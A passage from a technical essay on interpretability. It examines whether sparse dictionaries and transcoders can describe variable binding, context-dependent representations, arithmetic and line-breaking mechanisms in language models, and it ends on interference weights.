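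Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller, ordinary MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, and this dense copy could be used for a harder version of the test. Each of its neurons ended up mixing about 150 of the original neurons. It closely resembles language models as the catalogue view describes them, as large sparse networks squeezed into smaller dense ones. If a dictionary trained on the dense copy recovered the original neurons and still identified them in combinations absent from its training data, that would be strong evidence that dictionary learning can work when the catalogue view is true. If it failed even there, its failures on ordinary models would be little evidence about whether the view is true of them.

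## Can a fixed dictionary describe variables that a prompt creates?

A dictionary could identify every active feature correctly, even in new combinations, and still not show which features belong together. Consider "Ann has the red box, Bob the blue one" and "Ann has the blue box, Bob the red one". The two sentences use the same nine words, so overall they presumably activate much the same features, for two names, two colours, a box and possession. But a model asked for the colour of Bob's box should answer "blue" after the first sentence and "red" after the second. The sentences differ in how they bind colours to people, and only the prompt determines that binding.

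Recording each feature's position distinguishes the two sentences, because "red" is the fourth word in one and the eighth in the other. It still doesn't show who owns what. The names and the colour are at the same positions in "Ann has the red box that Bob wants" and "Ann wants the red box that Bob has", but Ann owns the box in the first sentence and Bob owns it in the second. Someone with a list of features and positions would have to work out the owner from the grammar, and would learn little about how the model does it.

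The model also has to bring the answer to the last position, where it makes its prediction, and attention does this by adding vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum has no order. If one vector stands for a duck and another for a capybara, their sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. A network that represents such relations must do more than add features.

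### Ways to record what belongs to what

Suppose the activation on "red" has to record that the red box is Ann's. Wattenberg and Viégas survey proposals for doing this, some of them decades old.

One way for a model to bind two concepts is matrix binding. If $x$ is the vector for "red" and $y$ the vector for "Ann", the activation becomes $x + A\,y$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix that maps $y$ to a different direction. The tag that an induction head reads works this way. An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn two entries for each concept, one for the plain vector and one for the transformed copy. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They could have similar labels but different effects. For example, "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" would be separate directions, and the one that best predicts toxic text might not be the one that best prevents it.

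A network could instead give every pair its own direction, by taking the outer product $x\,y^\top$ and compressing that table of numbers back into a vector. It could add a pointer, a code for the position where "Ann" occurs. Or it could put the same arbitrary mark, an identifier, on both "Ann" and "red", as a database links two records by a shared number. For 10,000 concepts, the dictionaries would differ greatly in size:

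| Scheme | What the activation on "red" contains | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | "red" and a transformed copy of "Ann" | 20,000 |
| Outer product | one direction for the pair "red, Ann" | 100,000,000 |
| Pointer | "red" and a code for position 1 | 10,000, and at most one per position |
| Identifier | "red" and a mark that "Ann" also has | 10,000, and a few marks |

If a model used outer products, most pairs would be too rare in the training sample for an SAE to find. It isn't clear that large models use this scheme. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model of images and text, and some signs of similar structure in older recurrent networks.

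Matrix binding can also represent nested structures, such as a phrase within a phrase. A binary tree needs only two matrices, one for left branches and one for right branches, because the network can apply them repeatedly. But each position in the tree has its own version of every concept. The tree has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, positions ten levels down, so a dictionary covering 10,000 concepts would need about 10 million entries for that level alone, even though two matrices generate them all.

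### Swapping the identifiers

There is good evidence that language models use something like identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the activations on the $k$-th person $e$ and the $k$-th country $a$ are

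$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms depend on the content, and the $b$ terms depend only on $k$. To answer a question about Alice, the model searches for the country whose identifier matches hers.

Nobody can observe $b_A(k)$ alone, but the difference $\Delta = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ is easier to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt compared second countries with first countries in 500 samples, so that the content roughly cancelled out. Adding $\Delta$ to the first country and subtracting it from the second should then exchange their identifiers:

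$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1), \qquad f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0)$$

The text is the same as before, but "Thailand" now has the identifier that matches Alice. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the text:

| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
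| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

After the exchange, the model almost always gave the other person's city. If it had been choosing between the two cities at random, about half of its answers would still have been right. Exchanging both sets of identifiers restored the original answers. In a separate test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes so that the two people's activations swapped positions. This had almost no effect, so the identifiers aren't simply the positions of the words.

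Identifiers from one task also worked in others. With three people and three countries, the model was right 88% of the time with the task's own identifiers, 80% with identifiers from a task about fruit, and 71% with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes. Identifiers from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%, and random vectors gave 31%, which is about chance. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the words by a different mechanism.

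An identifier refers to something without describing it. The mark on "Ann" and "red" would be the same if the text were about Alice and France. If a dictionary had an entry for this mark, the texts that activate it most would share little except that each mentions something first. The label "first pair" would be accurate, but it wouldn't specify who or what is in the pair. As with the loop counter, a reader has to know the procedure to see what the entry is for.

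Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that dictionary learning would find such entries. The identifiers in a text only need to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them, so they might be practically random across texts. In Feng and Steinhardt's tests, sums and extrapolations of known identifiers also worked as identifiers, which suggests a continuous space rather than a short list. But their swap used an average over hundreds of texts, which would have failed if every text had its own random identifiers. Dictionary learning might therefore find the identifiers for the first few pairs. Training SAEs on activations with known identifiers would test this, and Wattenberg and Viégas call for such experiments.

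### Order, words and pointers

Two or three pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of words and tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Their method relies on pairs of texts such as these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

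They ran the model on both, then copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the run on the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The order of the group ("second group") | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (the word "pie") | pie |

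Earlier studies, mostly with short lists, had concluded that models find the answer by the order of the groups. With 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order explained about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. There, the model relied more on the word in the question or on the pointer. Which mattered more depended on where the answer stood in its group. A token can't attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" no information from "tea" can reach the activation on "Tim". The model therefore uses the pointer to answer "Who loves tea?", because it can't search for a name that carries the word "tea".

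A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would give the same result in this test. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that isn't in the first text. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the earlier activation held a pointer, which fails if the text doesn't contain the word it points to. The label "cod" for that activation would correctly predict its effect in one text but not the other.

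They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The numbers $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ identify the groups picked out by order, the word in the question and the pointer, respectively. Order contributes a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle, and the other two contribute a single spike each. When fitted to Gemma 2 2B on a task about music, the formula scored 0.95 on a measure of similarity where 1 means identical predictions. A formula with order alone, as a single spike, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

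For 20 groups, the formula has only 44 fitted numbers, and it works whatever words fill the template. This is some evidence that a fixed description can cover variables that a prompt creates. But the researchers wrote the formula instead of finding it in a dictionary, and their texts follow strict templates. When they inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the word in the question mattered less, and order became very vague in the first half of the list.

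### Activations that depend on the whole context

Later activations can contain much more information about a text than earlier ones. In a September 2025 note, "Features & In-context learning", Anthropic studied this by comparing the features active on English texts with those active on their French translations. It measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If each version has 300 active features and they share 200, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5.

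The overlap was larger for longer samples. This could mean that the model builds up a fuller representation of the content as it reads, or just that longer texts activate more irrelevant features. To find out, the researchers compared single sentences from paired paragraphs and found more overlap between the last sentences than between the first. For unrelated English and French paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. This suggests that features become more specific to the content later in a text. The results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, show that an existing dictionary can capture some of what a context adds, but the researchers didn't test whether it can describe a relation that exists only in that context.

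*Priors in Time* comes closer to that test. Its starting point is that the usual SAE loss adds up separate terms for each token. If one reads the loss as a negative log probability, as is common in statistics, the sparsity penalty corresponds to the assumption

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

where $z_t$ contains the feature strengths at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. The product means that the features at each token are independent of those at every other token and come from the same distribution. A feature that has been active for a whole page thus costs as much at the next token as one that has just appeared, and the SAE expects as many active features at token 500 as at token 5.

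Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that activations in two language models violate this assumption. The number of dimensions in which the activations vary rose steadily with position in the text, and up to about 80% of the variance in an activation could be predicted from the activations on the previous 100 tokens or fewer. If the activations near some point vary in more dimensions than the SAE has active features, the SAE has to use different features for nearly identical activations. An SAE may still be able to follow a context, because the assumption is only a preference that accurate reconstruction can override.

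Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from the earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE encoder computes the new part, $z_{n,t}$, from what remains. Both parts use the same fixed dictionary $D$, but the sparsity penalty applies only to the new part. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, and its error of 0.139 on web text matched the best of them. Its predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs.

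The most relevant experiment used a structure created by the prompt. Lubana and colleagues assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "car" to the nine points of a small graph, then wrote a 500-token prompt by moving repeatedly from one point to a random neighbour. The model learned to predict neighbouring words, although this graph can't have been in its training data. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable part showed the graph's layout clearly, while the SAE features showed it only partly. The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with that of another point, to see whether the model would predict that point's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine points with the predictable part and for none with the SAE features.

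The method does better than SAEs here, but it controls the structure less than half the time. It is also less readable than a dictionary in some ways. Lubana and colleagues show that the usual labelling methods work on the new part, but the graph appears in the predictable part, which has no limit on how many features can be active and depends on everything that came before. They add that a single attention layer may miss some kinds of dependence, and that their method still treats the new parts as independent of each other.

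A more conservative remedy, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026), keeps all the features sparse. It reserves 20% of them for information that lasts, and trains these to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. On a text spliced together from Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active features stayed fairly steady within each passage and changed at the joins. Those features describe topic and style well, but they wouldn't by themselves distinguish Ann's red box from Bob's, since both sentences have the same topic throughout.

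### Prompts as programs

A prompt can also contain instructions, and in theory there is no limit to what they can make a fixed network do. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is one finite transformer $\Gamma$ with the following property. For every computable function $\varphi$ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ such that, for every input $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined,

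$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

The weights are the same for all functions, and the prompt for a function is the same for all its inputs. Simple, fixed procedures convert the input into tokens and extract the answer from the output.

The proof builds $\Gamma$ by hand. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, and the instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction or halt. This program, for example, changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0:

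0. If the cell contains 0, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 0.
2. Halt.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.

As the transformer runs a program, it writes a record of its steps and uses that record to determine the machine's current state. Transformers can't do this without the written steps.

A complete dictionary for $\Gamma$ might have entries for instructions, digits and steps, and it would be the same for every program. But nobody could tell from it whether a given prompt sorts a list or multiplies two numbers. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. So even a complete account of $\Gamma$'s weights, which could explain every step, could not provide a general method for predicting which prompts make $\Gamma$ run forever.

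The proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. The number of digits the network needs also grows, slowly, with the length of the input and the running time. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume instead that precision is fixed and that activations stay within a radius $r$. If the model can't distinguish values within the same interval of width $\varepsilon$, then prompts of $m$ vectors with $d$ dimensions each can produce at most

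$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs, provided that the model always picks the most likely token. With $r = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $d = 2$ and $m = 3$, that makes $5^6$, or 15,625. A vocabulary of ten tokens has 100,000 sequences of length five, so no prompt of that length can produce most of them.

Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of outputs is still finite for prompts of any length, but they need a stronger assumption. They treat a prompt as a distribution of vectors and assume that the model can't distinguish two prompts whose distributions are close enough. In a prompt of a million tokens, changing one token hardly alters the distribution. Qiu and colleagues' transformer has to find single steps in a record of any length, so it can't satisfy this assumption, and the two theorems don't contradict each other.

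Experiments support the limit for short prompts. Meyer and colleagues searched for up to five input vectors that would make a model produce a given text. The search usually succeeded for texts up to a certain length and soon failed beyond it. That length grew in proportion to the number of vectors, but the simplest version of their formula overestimated the growth by a factor of about 8 to 20. They also trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a length that differed between models.

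The bound is finite but too large to help anyone list a model's behaviours. With 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 distinguishable values in each, it is $10^{6144}$ for a single input vector. Real models also have a maximum prompt length, so their number of outputs is finite even without the theorem. The result does rule out the claim that a real transformer can run every program a prompt might contain.

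### A finite set of slots

A finite dictionary may be enough to describe open-ended variables, just as a finite manual describes a computer's fixed instructions and registers even though people can write any number of programs for it. The description might only need features for content, a limited set of identifiers and pointers, and an account of the attention heads that match them. Identifiers that work across tasks and a formula with 44 numbers that works for any names both support this. The description also needs no more slots than the model can distinguish, and that number is limited if the model confuses nearby identifiers and loses track of order in long lists.

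For Ann and Bob, such a description would have the same entries for both sentences. What differs is the assignment:

| Identifier | "Ann has the red box, Bob the blue one" | "Ann has the blue box, Bob the red one" |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, red | Ann, blue |
| Second | Bob, blue | Bob, red |

To explain an answer, we have to read from the activations, for each new prompt, which person has which box. We also have to find out whether the model retrieved the colour by order, by the name in the question or by a pointer, since its reliance on each method changes with the length of the list and the position of the answer. If the prompt contains a program, we have to explain what the program computes too. A dictionary fixed in advance can't contain any of this. Twenty people and twenty boxes allow $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, assignments, though the one in a particular text takes only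 twenty lines to write down.

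## Does the dictionary capture a general rule or a list of its cases?

A description of how a model adds two digits can predict every answer and still be wrong about how the model gets there. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, and a dictionary could have one feature for each, so that the feature for "6 and 9" is active only on 6 + 9 and makes "15" more likely. The single rule $s = a + b$ could also describe the model. Both descriptions give the right output in all 100 cases, so comparing outputs on pairs of digits can't tell them apart.

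The rule for addition and a table of its cases differ outside the cases in the table. A table of pairs needs 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and $10^{20}$ for ten-digit numbers, while the rule stays the same. They also differ if someone changes a number inside the network. Suppose the network stores digits as plain numbers and a researcher changes the 6 in 6 + 9 to 6.5. A network that adds will produce 15.5, but a table has no entry for 6.5.

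Whether the dictionary captures a rule or a list affects how far one can trust a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit gives us reason to expect right answers on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using that circuit. A list of memorized sums gives no such reason. But an interpretability method that finds a list may be describing the network correctly. People who add long numbers on paper remember the single-digit sums and apply a rule for carrying, and a network might do something similar.

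### A transcoder that memorizes

A transcoder can learn a table entry that the network doesn't have, as Olah showed in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). His network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the network's neurons almost exactly.

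Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognizes $p$ and writes out the answer for $p$, although the network has no special treatment of $p$ at all. As with the entry for a whole blue square, the sparsity penalty rewards this, because $p$ then needs one active feature instead of three. The more often $p$ occurs and the heavier the penalty, the more the transcoder gains by memorizing it.

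The answer is still right on $p$ itself, but it is wrong when the input changes a little. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is active. On $p$, the feature has strength $3 - 2 = 1$ and the output is (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.9, the strength drops to 0.9 and the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The network gives (0.9, 1, 1), because it handles each number separately.

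The Jacobian, a matrix that contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, records exactly this kind of difference. Olah's proposed remedy is to penalize the transcoder when its Jacobian differs from the network's. Computing both matrices in full would be too expensive, but one can multiply each by random vectors $v$ and compare the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

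In the toy network, this removed the memorized feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. A transcoder could also match the derivatives artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the derivatives but are barely active. A perfect match would also be undesirable on a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will have one large component for that feature and perhaps nine small ones that are by-products of superposition.

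Olah asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting. Its example shows that this failure can happen even when a transcoder has to match the network after every layer, but it can't show how often the failure happens in language models. Those models may well memorize some texts themselves, and a feature for a memorized text would then be correct.

He also distinguishes dictionaries that give unfaithful descriptions, which get the mechanism wrong as in the example above, from those whose descriptions are faithful but needlessly complicated, for instance because they use hundreds of features to approximate something the network stores as one smooth curve. He worries more about unfaithful descriptions, because a complicated one can still be true.

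### Replacing features with transforms

A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, and the input sets only its strength. If the answer to 6 + 9 needs a different direction from the answer to 6 + 8, the transcoder needs different features for them. In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed units that apply a whole matrix to the input:

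$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active, much as an encoder does for a feature. The product $U_t V_t$ is a low-rank matrix, so what the transform writes depends on what it reads. The sum is again trained to imitate an MLP layer, with a penalty that keeps most transforms inactive.

To see how this could shorten a table, suppose that a model stores the last digit of a number as a point on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. Adding 9 then means rotating the point by 324 degrees, whatever the first digit is. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees, and 216 + 324 = 540, which is the same angle as 180, the position of 5. A rotation is a linear map, so ten transforms, one for each second digit, could replace 100 pair features. (This is an idealized case, and the group didn't report finding these ten rotations.)

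On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, transforms reproduced the MLP's output with much less error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. Even the smallest set of transforms did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. In the 18-layer research model, the transforms' Jacobians were also closer to the original MLP's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' Jacobians matched less well as the transcoders grew, while the match for transforms stayed fairly stable.

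These comparisons favour transforms partly because they count one active transform as equal to one active feature, which makes transforms look simpler than they are. A transcoder with ten active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 10, while ten active transforms of rank 32, the lowest rank the group used on Haiku, can reach rank 320. Some of the closer match may also come from imitating the by-products of superposition that Olah thinks a method should ignore.

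The conditions under which a transform is active seem about as easy to interpret as features. For example, one transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to say what a transform does when it is active. In attribution graphs, some transforms performed recognizable steps, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform through which a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature. The group describes the method as unfinished. It hopes transforms can account for concepts too rare to have a dictionary entry by treating each as a common feature followed by a common transform, but has not tested this.

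### Circles and curves

The circle of digits was hypothetical, but in 2024 Joshua Engels and co-authors reported that real language models represent the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can capture this, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. A natural guess was that a model works out "three days after Friday" by moving three steps around the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the guess on Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, and it was wrong for that model. They found a circle at the word that names the day. But the model combines the day with the number of days around layer 18, at the last token, and they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

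The model instead uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". The model seems to compute the sum even when its final answer is wrong, since activations copied from month questions it got wrong still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and that step could rely on a lookup table.

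So a shape in the activations is no better than a feature label as evidence of what the network computes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) makes the related point that models can end up with similar periodic representations of numbers but differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a curve that a model does use. In text with a fixed line width, Haiku predicts where each line will break. To do this, it must count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

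A dictionary of 10 million features contained ten that represent the number of characters so far in a line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. The ten features divide this curve into overlapping pieces, and combining neighbouring features reproduces it well, apart from slight kinks. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model relies on that part.

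The two descriptions differ most in how they explain the comparison with the line width. An attention head does this by rotating one curve against the other. In a simplified version, a count of $i$ and a width of $k$ are points on a circle at angles $i\theta$ and $k\theta$, and the head's matrix adds an offset of $\varepsilon$ characters. The attention score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

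The same rotation works for every line width. With $\varepsilon = 5$, for example, the score peaks at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. If the character position and the line width were points on a straight line, their product would grow with $i \times k$ and would have no peak where they match. The real curve uses more than two dimensions, which makes the peak narrower. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

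In terms of features, the same head is a list of weights for pairs of features, such as "35–50 characters so far" and "previous line of 40–60 characters". The list is correct, but a reader has to notice the pattern in it to see that the head performs one operation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

| | Features | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| A particular count | Two or three overlapping features | One point |
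| Comparison with the line width | Many weights for pairs of features | One rotation per head |
| How the group found it | By training a dictionary | By hand, after the features had shown what to look for |

The last row matters in practice because the group made little progress when they first tried to understand the task with probes alone. They were looking for the wrong quantities, and the dictionary separated the count from the width. Even then, labels weren't enough to distinguish the dozens of features that had something to do with line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on artificial texts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* likewise reports that features in open models track position in the line, but that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

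Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, though some features also split according to line width. It isn't clear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in three open models, using four other ordered quantities, including indentation and bracket depth. They found similar curves when the model could read the quantity from individual tokens, but higher-dimensional or incoherent structures when it had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from the text's meaning.

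### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For addition, there is a good argument that part of the lookup table is in the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". One path finds the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and in these, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the estimate give 95.

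The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is a fairly general table entry. It responds to both 16 + 29 and 36 + 59, so even if the number ending in 6 must come first, it covers 100 of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The fixed connections between features showed the same arrangement across all these sums. For instance, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

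Ameisen and colleagues also give a reason why the model needs some intermediate step like this. It is the obstacle that skip-trigrams met in the texts about colours and directions. Before the threshold, a ReLU neuron's input $g(x,y)$ is a sum of separate contributions from the two digits, so

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

No neuron can detect a sum in one step from separate features for the two digits. For example, a neuron that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

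The same limit applies to transcoder features, which makes the argument less decisive. The argument doesn't cover Llama's MLP neurons, because they multiply two values computed from the input. But a transcoder trained on Llama would still have features that don't multiply, and might need lookup features to imitate a layer that has no lookup table. Even for ReLU neurons, the argument only shows that some intermediate step is necessary, and that step doesn't have to use one entry per pair.

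Studies of neurons provide better evidence, because neurons exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. Before the Haiku study, Nikankin and co-authors had found neurons that act as simple heuristics for addition. For example, some respond to sums in a certain range or with a certain remainder. The features in Haiku look much like these neurons.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models store numbers on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much as one moves the hand of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts describe much the same method, with theirs describing the computing steps and the other describing the representations. But they also found features that don't fit the clock-like method, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.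 Lindsey, Chen and their co-authors were more critical in their July 2025 work on transforms, writing that the lookup features miss key structure in the model.

In the Llama study, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that do much of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period together represent the answer as a position on a circle.

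With only 28 neurons, the layer can't have a separate neuron for each of the 100 digit pairs, but some of its neurons resemble table entries. In the questions about time, one neuron combines a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for offsets that are one more than a multiple of five. A table of remainders could be much shorter than a table of digits, because a number's remainders after dividing by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. There are 4 pairs of remainders for 2 and 25 for 5, so 29 entries could replace the 100. For example, 6 + 9 is odd and divisible by 5, so it ends in 5. An accurate description of a network might therefore contain a table that differs from the one in the dictionary.

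### Telling a real table from an imposed one

Suppressing lookup features is the obvious way to test whether the layer uses a table, but it would probably disrupt the answers even if the layer didn't. In Haiku, the results mostly agreed with the graph, and suppressing the features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Whatever method the layer uses to work out the last digit, its output for 36 + 59 has to contain something that leads to a 5. The lookup feature writes in roughly that direction, so subtracting it damages the answer.

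A more informative experiment would remove the neurons or weights that matter most for 6 + 9, perhaps found with parameter decomposition, and measure accuracy on all 100 digit pairs. Accuracy should fall only on sums with that pair if the network has a separate entry for it, but if the network uses a shared calculation, accuracy should also fall on other pairs, in a pattern that reflects the calculation. Feucht and colleagues did something close to this on questions about months. They switched off just the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, and probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Those neurons are evidently part of a shared calculation. Because of superposition, a neuron may serve several unrelated entries, so errors on other pairs are evidence of a shared calculation only if they follow such a pattern.

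The method also needs a control. One could build a network that adds by a known rule, as Olah did for absolute values, and train a second network on 100 pairs with arbitrary answers, which it can only memorize. If transcoders find one feature per pair in both networks, then finding such features in Haiku is little evidence of whether Haiku uses a rule or has memorized the answers. The next step would be to change the representation of 6 slightly and compare how the original layer and the transcoder respond, as the Jacobian penalty does.

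With a small model, researchers can also withhold a pair of numbers from the network's own training. If the network has never seen 6 + 9 and still answers 15, it can't have looked up that pair. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that would suit this test, because it uses one circuit for addition whether a prompt gives the numbers as digits or as variables.

If a dictionary worked on new cases, it would be more than a simple list, but that wouldn't show which rule the transformer uses. In a discussion of *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, one participant suggested that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Someone replied that two networks could both multiply any numbers perfectly and still do it in different ways.

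## Can explanations of single inputs be joined into a general account?

A collection of attribution graphs is a list of cases, because the edges of each graph contain attention weights and feature strengths specific to one prompt. To learn how the model will handle another prompt, a researcher has to trace that prompt too or find something that all the graphs have in common.

One could also read the connections from the weights instead of from the graphs. The factors that connect transcoder features, which researchers call virtual weights, are the same for every text. A good dictionary and a full list of virtual weights should together give a circuit diagram of the whole model. The main obstacle is that many virtual weights are interference weights, the by-products of superposition mentioned earlier.

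### Where interference weights come from

The toy network that stores five features in two dimensions is a small example. Its task is to return every feature unchanged, so ideally each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the other four with a weight of 0. The virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$, which are the dot products from the earlier example. They are 1 for a feature and itself, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Of the 25 connections, the 20 between different features exist only because five directions can't all be at right angles to each other in a plane. Someone who read the weights as a circuit diagram would wrongly conclude that every feature excites two others and strongly inhibits another two.

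In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. When they trained two copies of the network from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

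In that network, useful weights also tend to be large, so a simple size threshold would remove much of the interference. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the network has to imitate a random sparse circuit instead of returning its input. Useful weights and interference weights then overlapped in size, as they seem to for the base64 feature in a real one-layer model. The group tried to tell them apart with easily computed measures, such as how often a connection has any effect and how large its average effect is. These measures looked more promising when the group judged them by how much of the total benefit they preserved instead of how many useful weights they found.

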